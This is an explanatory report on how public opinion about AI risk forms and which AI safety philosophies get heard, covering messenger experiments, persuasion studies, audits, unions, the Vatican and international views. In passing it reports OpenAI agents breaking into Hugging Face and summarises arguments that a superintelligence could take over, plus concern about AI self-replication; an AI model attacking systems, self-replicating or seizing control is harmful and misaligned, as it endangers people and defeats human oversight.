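Meyer attributed Americans' fear of AI to warnings from famous people. To test whether it matters who gives the warning, a researcher has to keep the message the same and change only the speaker.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of hearing one view on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI helps the environment by saving energy, and others that AI harms it by using so much energy. Half of each group got the message from a scientist and half from a journalist, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

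| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures show the difference from the control group. Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most 2. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a clear difference to only one, people's interest in a refrigerator with AI. One such result among so many is about what chance would produce. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger made no difference.

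The negative message also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. This fits the February result in Hoes and Gilardi's study, where a warning about one danger raised concern about another.

A scientist and a journalist are fairly similar messengers, though, because most people would expect both to report facts. A politician differs more from either. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports on a survey that randomly assigned 1,690 American adults to see one of two versions of a question about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69 percent when the question didn't mention Bernie Sanders, who had proposed the idea, and 64 percent when it did. Among Republicans, mentioning him cut support from 59 to 48 percent.

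The 5-point overall drop could be due to chance, since the survey's margin of error implies that random variation could produce a difference of about 5.6 points between two halves of the sample. If a third of the sample were Republicans, the equivalent margin for them would be nearly 10 points, so their 11-point drop is just large enough to take seriously. Their drop is also unsurprising, because people tend to distrust politicians from the opposing party. However, the question was about who should own AI companies, and a warning about danger may have a different effect.

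The evidence closest to Meyer's claim comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Participants who heard this version took future risks much more seriously, and many were horrified.

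If this result is right, a documented event persuades people better than three of the most famous names in the industry do. However, these were small group discussions, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one about dehumanisation, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The August groups also met after several more weeks of news. But most of their members had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the public had barely noticed it.

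Conservatives in particular may have discounted the executives because of who they were. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a second summary of the June survey, found that 43 percent of adults thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves. Only 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, and a third felt they didn't know enough to say.

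*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, also randomly assigned each expert to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading. Each author made a different argument, so the design cannot separate the effect of Russell's reputation from the effect of what he wrote. Each group also had only about 28 people.

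The effect of who speaks is therefore much less tested than the effect of what they say. No published experiment seems to give people the same warning of catastrophe from a chief executive, an academic, a former employee and a campaigner. Such a study would need a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two messengers, a researcher needs about

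*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people for each messenger. For a small difference of 0.1, that is about 1,570 each, or nearly 6,300 for all four.

Even if such a study found no difference, famous messengers could still matter a great deal. An experimenter makes sure that everyone reads the message, but outside the experiment a warning from an unknown academic may never reach a newspaper. A chief executive's name could help mainly by getting the warning published. If so, the concentration of public voice would affect which arguments people hear more than how they react to them.

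### Hearing the other side

Most people who hear a warning about AI also hear someone dismiss it, but researchers have hardly studied the effect of hearing both. The closest thing to a test was a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case that AI could cause human extinction and then answered questions for much longer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the host, physicist Greg Kestin, calls their 35-minute conversation "two-sided" because Kestin raised counterarguments collected from colleagues.

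Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to 70 percent. As with the median in AI Impacts' surveys, this exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their estimates. People who knew little about the subject changed theirs the most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

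The surveys had no control group, and people who have just applauded a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Half of the about 180 attendees are missing from the results, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been the least impressed. The result also can't show how hearing the counterarguments affected people's views, since everyone who heard Soares heard them too.

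Research on other subjects suggests that this kind of balance may have helped him. Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many earlier experiments in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) and found that messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they raised opposing arguments and refuted them, but less persuasive if they mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them. Soares got to answer every objection, so his audience heard the more persuasive kind of message. A debate in which LeCun had equal time might have had a different effect.

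In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages about urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. They found that competition changed the influence of frames but did not remove it, and that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. If that holds for AI, a faction with most of the public voice but weak arguments would have less influence than its share of the coverage suggests. It would also help explain why the Hugging Face story did better than a list of famous names.

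Other studies of warnings about AI have the same weakness as the Harvard one. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes tests in which American and Dutch participants rated their views before and after an article or video about extinction, with everyone in a test receiving the same item. In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, an item from The Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The write-up suggests that trusted outlets are more effective, which may be right, but The Economist's item also differed from the others in content. The effect is about eight times the one that Hoes and Gilardi found for capability on a ten-point scale. Some of the gap could be due to the longer text or to participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

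### How long the effect lasts

A change of opinion matters more if it lasts until an election than if it fades after ten minutes. The best measurements of how long persuasion lasts come from experiments on other topics, in which a chatbot or a person talked with people to try to change their minds.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model for about nine minutes, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in a September 2026 follow-up that only 14 percent of the AI's effect remained and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, an AI and professional canvassers persuaded people to give to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision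 about four and a half months later.

Reading five headlines takes less effort than a nine-minute conversation, so the effect of reading them probably fades at least as fast. If 40 percent of the quarter-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment lasted a month, a tenth of a point would remain. A single article or thread is therefore unlikely to change public opinion for long.

Repeated warnings could have a larger effect, and this is where concentration would matter most. Suppose each week's news raises concern by *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After many weeks, the total levels off at

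total = *e* / (1 − *r*)

If 80 percent of the effect carries over from each week to the next, 41 percent remains after four weeks (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), which is close to what the British experiment found. The effects of steady weekly news would then add up to five times the effect of one week's news. If one week's news raises concern by 0.25 points (*e* = 0.25), steady warnings would raise it by 1.25 points on a five-point scale, which would be a very large change.

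That calculation assumes that the fiftieth warning has as much effect as the first and that nobody argues back. Neither is likely, and the flat trend in Pew's polls after August 2023 counts against the effects adding up in this way. A researcher could measure the cumulative effect by sending people headlines every week for several months, with each group getting either a single school of thought or a mixture, and asking for their views again a month after the last batch.

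## Which other safety philosophies are heard

Steady warnings of extinction should have less effect on people who also hear other accounts of what makes AI dangerous. There are many such accounts, but their reach is hard to compare because there is no common measure for a book's sales, a paper's citations and any laws a campaign helped pass. People who fear extinction also disagree with each other more than most coverage suggests.

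### Disagreement among people who fear disaster

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without designing its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system ends up with goals nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They expect a superintelligence with its own goals to have uses for the energy and matter that people depend on, and to win any conflict over them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody would survive this one, so they want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

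The heads of some labs agree that the danger is serious. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 percent. They continue to build AI because they think careful developers can avoid disaster. The central question is whether researchers can learn to control a superintelligence by practising on weaker systems. Slower progress gives researchers useful time only if methods that work on a model too weak to overpower anyone also work on a stronger one. Otherwise, it only delays the disaster. Paul Christiano's position falls between these two views. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce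 the risk to an acceptable level.

Not all supporters of a pause share Yudkowsky's reasons. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist moving to Harvard's school of government, said in the Shapira interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause but would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about extinction. He fears that a few companies will hold extremely powerful AI while everyone else grows weak and dependent, and an AI that reliably obeys its owner makes that outcome easier.

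| | Main fear | Pause | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence with goals nobody chose | Yes, by treaty | Nowhere near ready |
| Amodei | Loss of control or misuse during a race | No, but a slower pace | Essential |
| Casper | A few companies with too much power | Yes | Should stop |

Readers seldom see these differences. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* plays down even the difference between people who promote AI and people who fear it, because both proclaim its awesome power. Both groups do forecast very powerful AI, but it matters a great deal to a legislator whether the person testifying wants audits or a worldwide ban.

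The book became a New York Times bestseller, though bestseller lists rank books without showing how many people bought them. Its clearest political result was convincing Congressman Greg Casar, who went on to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's bill.

### Audits and accountability

AI ethics researchers consider a system safe when it treats people fairly and someone is held accountable for the harm it does. Their evidence typically comes from audits. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 faces to test three companies' software for guessing a person's gender. The software misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released more accurate versions. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit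 had not covered, still made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The three companies might have improved their software anyway, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism led them to improve it sooner.

These researchers have also influenced law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk, and New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. But a law can pass without having much effect. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The New York law lets employers decide whether their software falls under it, so Wright's team couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

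Gebru's public voice grew in autumn 2026, when she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, introduced the same interview with the news that AI executives had just signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, which fitted Gebru's complaint about self-regulation.

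A large advantage of existing law is that a court can award damages for a wrongful arrest without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. But liability comes after the harm, and a court can't take more from a company than the company has. Liability would do little to deter a disaster that cost trillions of dollars or left nobody to sue, so anyone who takes such disasters seriously needs rules that apply earlier.

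Gebru has also been on CNN, where she objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she fears that this takes decisions about AI out of public debate. Her colleagues object more to the role reporters give them than to being shut out. The linguist Emily Bender told Prospect that critics get ignored or put in the "sceptics box". Prospect also reports that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow". Sceptics on such programmes are expected to react to someone else's forecast, which leaves them little time to discuss issues such as hiring software.

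### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the public has heard only two stories about extinction warnings, that they are true or that they are a trick. In an October 2026 essay in Normal Tech, they propose a third, that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. Their own philosophy puts resilience ahead of alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend. Resilience means strengthening everything around the system so that society can absorb the harm, no matter which model causes it.

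*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be brittle, because harm depends on circumstances the model can't see. A persuasive email to a stranger may be marketing or the start of a fraud. A model with access to the user's private records could judge better, but that access creates a new security risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters or faster repair of software flaws.

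Their best example of neglected resilience has nothing to do with AI. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Applied to all 7.7 billion people alive at the time, that is about $8 billion to $15 billion a year, while 5 percent of the world economy was about $4.4 trillion:

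8 ÷ 4,400 ≈ 0.2 percent

15 ÷ 4,400 ≈ 0.3 percent

In purely financial terms, preparation would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by two or three chances in a thousand. Yet governments didn't prepare, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief but not on prevention. They credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparation but reject the movement's use of the same reasoning about extinction by AI.

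Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its experts have no habit of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks from coverage because the losses could exceed what insurers can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor even say that Amodei's fear of AI agents taking over the internet deserves study. They accept some of the scenarios that worry safety researchers and disagree mainly about the remedy and the cause, because they see AI as amplifying weaknesses that society already has.

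Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly because companies and governments take decades to reorganise around a new technology. The strongest objection is that attackers don't have to wait for this. OpenAI agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face even though nobody there had adopted them. Better defences would have helped there, but they might be useless against the kind of system Yudkowsky describes. The disagreement comes down to whether any AI will ever be that much more capable than people who have good AI tools of their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

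The essay has done well among people who read about policy. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) recommended it, and Narayanan presented its argument, first published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, at the World Bank. It has had less success with the wider public. Quartz explains that researchers who expect neither salvation nor extinction rarely get wide attention because their message lacks drama. Others have come to similar views independently. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in the Breakthrough Journal, was written by two people who spent their careers disputing apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement. They claim no expertise in AI, but they make the useful point that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

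### Harm that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms with extinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity, from accumulative risk. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and lost jobs interact and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

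Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 100 today and loses 3 percent of that capacity each year. After 20 years it can withstand only 54 (100 × 0.97²⁰), so a shock of 60 would break it. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores that societies also repair themselves. Nobody knows how to measure such a capacity or whether AI is lowering it. But if Kasirzadeh is right, an AI ethics researcher who fights disinformation is also reducing existential risk.

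In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) also disputes the idea that AI safety means preventing extinction. She and Bálint Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. The review leaves out blogs and preprints, so it probably understates research on extinction, but it does show that there is a large body of ordinary safety engineering. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to treat AI as earlier generations treated aircraft and medicines, with backup systems, constant monitoring and standards that change with the evidence.

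Narayanan and Kapoor credit Atoosa Kasirzadeh with the concept of accumulative risk, but mostly scholars use it. Reporters have no single event to cover when the damage is gradual.

### Workers, parents and neighbours

Many people who want limits on AI have no opinion about superintelligence. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, interviewed in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), treats AI as mostly a labour issue. He borrows the term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, and calls a person directed by one a "reverse centaur". His examples are workers like Uber drivers who take orders from an algorithm. On this view, what matters is who controls the work, and even a fairly stupid system can do a lot of harm if the wrong employer uses it.

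Unions have put this view into practice. About 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. They won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI, a kind of binding limit that no open letter about AI has placed on a company.

Parents have had a similar effect through courts and hearings. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months. She testified to the Senate in September 2025, and the next month California enacted a law that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Meanwhile, opponents of data centres blocked or delayed dozens of projects in early 2026.

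These campaigners succeed partly because they start with people who already have something in common, such as a workplace, a school or a water supply. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking writers, towns that oppose data centres and researchers who write about the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding.

### The Vatican

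The Catholic Church, with about 1.4 billion members, has the largest existing audience of any institution that has taken a position on AI. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to the subject. *Magnifica Humanitas* is 42,300 words long, according to Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026). It condemns the use of AI in war, warns of "new digital slaveries" and rejects the sacrifice of jobs for profit. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), also lists weaker human relationships, less critical thinking and more concentrated power among the dangers. For Leo, safety means protecting human dignity, which an AI can damage even when it does exactly what its owner wants.

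The major newspapers covered the encyclical, and the church also has its own channels. Ayetan, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, reported the launch for the association of Catholic bishops in Africa and offered readers the text in several languages. Nobody has measured how many priests preached on it or how many Catholics changed their minds. The Vatican's reach could be larger than press coverage suggests, because a parishioner who hears a sermon may pay more attention than someone who scrolls past a post. It could also be much smaller than the church's membership suggests.

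A frontier lab was represented even at the presentation of Pope Leo's first encyclical, which addressed AI ethics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows Leo greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who took part. The church presumably wanted to influence the people who build AI, but the invitation also gave Anthropic some of the church's moral authority. Other churches have spoken with less publicity. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023.

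### Accelerationists and open models

Accelerationists think moving slowly is the greater danger. Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". In an earlier essay that Texas Public Radio describes, he argued that past waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of extinction are overblown. The argument about lives has some force, since people die waiting for a drug that arrives five years late, even if nobody can name them. But it holds only if faster AI doesn't cause a larger disaster, which is disputed.

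The accelerationist view has had more influence on the American government than on the American public. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July adopted much of the accelerationists' programme. Yet most Americans want to slow or stop AI development. David Sacks influenced policy through a job in the White House, so he didn't need to persuade most voters.

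Supporters of open models make a different case, although investors such as Andreessen often back both. They say that publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Opponents reply that nobody can recall a published model and that users can strip out its safeguards. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge the dispute in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024):

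marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk from tools people already have

A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email poses little marginal risk if any search engine explains it too. Marginal risk can change with each new model, because one that could plan a serious cyberattack might add much more. The US Commerce Department used the same idea in a 2024 report that advised monitoring open models instead of restricting them. The head of Hugging Face also speaks for open models, and briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026 alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a caption in Goodman's article.

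### China, India and Africa

American politicians argue about China far more than they listen to anyone from China. Texas Public Radio reports that at a Washington conference in September 2026, Sanders called for a treaty with China, while Steve Bannon called for cutting China off from American AI.

Chinese officials define safety broadly. The country's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers discrimination and illegal content as well as the possibility of future AI escaping human control. Rules from 2023 also require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that criticises the party is unsafe in the same legal sense as one that leaks private data. Few people outside China would accept that part of the definition, but some of the country's leading scientists share the fears of Western safety researchers. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner like Bengio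 and Hinton, joined them in a statement from Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Concern about losing control of AI therefore extends well beyond California, though Western newspaper readers could easily believe otherwise.

The public in China is more hopeful about AI. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites, 83 percent of respondents there thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

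India's government promoted its own view by hosting the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It named the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, and India's national AI guidelines include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. The government's main worry is that Indians will miss out on AI's benefits or depend on foreign companies for them.

The researcher Sara Hooker made a related argument on Indian television, in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She said that a group of large companies would dictate a slowdown and everyone else would have to accept their pace. Hooker co-founded an AI company, Adaption, and so has a stake in the issue, but the problem is real. A limit on training that keeps today's leaders ahead would look much less fair to people in Bengaluru than to people in San Francisco.

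African governments have also concentrated on access, and the African Union's 2024 strategy presents AI mainly as a tool for development. African workers have a more direct connection to safety. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse so that ChatGPT could be trained to avoid them. Few people ask these workers what safety means, though their labeling made ChatGPT safer.

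The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Gebru's DAIR Institute supports, asks data workers for their views. Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Data Workers’ Inquiry receives Award of Distinction at Prix Ars Electronica 2026* (2026) reports that 35 data workers from 13 countries have taken part since 2024, and that the project won a prize from a festival of art and technology. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online. Only some of them label data for AI, but even a small share would far outnumber the Inquiry's 35 participants.

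### Whether to widen the movement

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join forces with people who have other complaints about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in April 2026 that they should. It says that for years safety advocates preferred private meetings with executives and officials to public campaigning, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race, and that industry lobbyists and populists filled the gap. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "nearly all white" and mostly men. Meanwhile, an NBC News poll found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

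The article proposes using everyday worries to introduce people to the safety community's concern. Someone who fears losing a job to AI already accepts that companies may build systems people can't control, which is close to that concern. Alex McCoy of Humans First said that people's attention to immediate problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

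Transformer also suggests that a broader coalition could channel anger into politics. It cites the arrest of a 20-year-old over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April. The suspect had written about existential risk and posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt and condemned the attack. One case can't show that a larger movement would have stopped him, and many large movements have had violent followers.

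There is better evidence that warnings of extinction recruit poorly. The EA Forum essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised trial from March 2026 in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. PauseAI's largest protest up to then, in London that February, drew about 300 people. The trial's result matches that of the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so either is less likely to be a fluke.

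Defenders of a narrow message reply that it may be worth more even if fewer people like it. In 2024, officials and companies were stretching "AI safety" to cover biased image generators. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Yudkowsky said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair were different projects and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agreed that people should say precisely what worries them. Others quoted in the article feared that conservatives would come to hear "safety" as "woke AI". Vice-president Vance's speech in Paris the next year suggests they were right to worry about the word, since he preferred to discuss opportunity rather than safety.

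Blurring can also hide disagreement. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has called a group that unites around a word its members define differently a "conflationary alliance". Such an alliance is strong until its members have to agree on what a law should say. The Washington conference had this problem, since Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and a national regulator. If a coalition wins a law on chatbots for children, the members who joined to prevent extinction may lose most of their allies.

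Leicht adds in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that good safety policy keeps changing, and a mass movement can't easily change its demands to match. For instance, whether regulators should focus on training or on the computing power models use afterwards depends on how the technology develops. This is a serious objection, though the labour movement has updated its demands for more than a century by letting elected leaders negotiate the details. A reader of Transformer raised the more immediate problem that a movement that looks like one more left-wing cause won't persuade a right-wing administration.

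Leicht takes a position between these two in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, suggesting that separate groups make separate arguments, with one appealing to voters who care about security and another working with unions. Each group could then be honest about its reasons. But opponents will compare the messages and call the whole effort a front, as they did with Humans First.

In their October essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with safety advocates that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, so the two sides could campaign together for better cyber defences without settling whether a superintelligence is coming. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more urgent warnings lead to better policy. Anyone who thinks the warnings do harm will find it hard to campaign with Yudkowsky, and he would probably be as reluctant to campaign for resilience if it became a substitute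 for stopping AI development.

### Which routes worked

Jacob Coxon's viral thread drew by far the most attention, but going viral was also the least reliable route, since Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google soon afterwards made little impression. Coxon's thread helped people who already had an argument ready. Soares and Yudkowsky had reached far fewer readers with their book, but because of it worried lawmakers had someone to call.

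Groups with an existing constituency got less attention but more binding results. The writers' contract, the California chatbot law and the blocked data centres all restrict what particular companies can do. The members of these groups had a specific grievance and somebody to negotiate with or vote against. The Vatican has a large following but no comparable way to apply pressure, and its influence will depend on whether bishops and Catholic politicians take up the encyclical.

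Access to government changed policy fastest. Accelerationists got much of what they wanted within months of an election, although most of the public opposed them, and they could lose it just as quickly after another. AI ethics researchers took longer to influence the law in Europe and New York, but laws are harder to reverse than executive orders.

Some views that represent many people are still rarely heard in public in the West. Chinese scientists who fear losing control of AI could tell Americans whether a treaty is realistic. Indian and African officials, who represent more than a third of humanity, ask who will benefit from AI. Data labelers know what AI systems learn from and how cleaning up that data affects the people who do it, but many have signed confidentiality agreements, so reporters have trouble quoting them.
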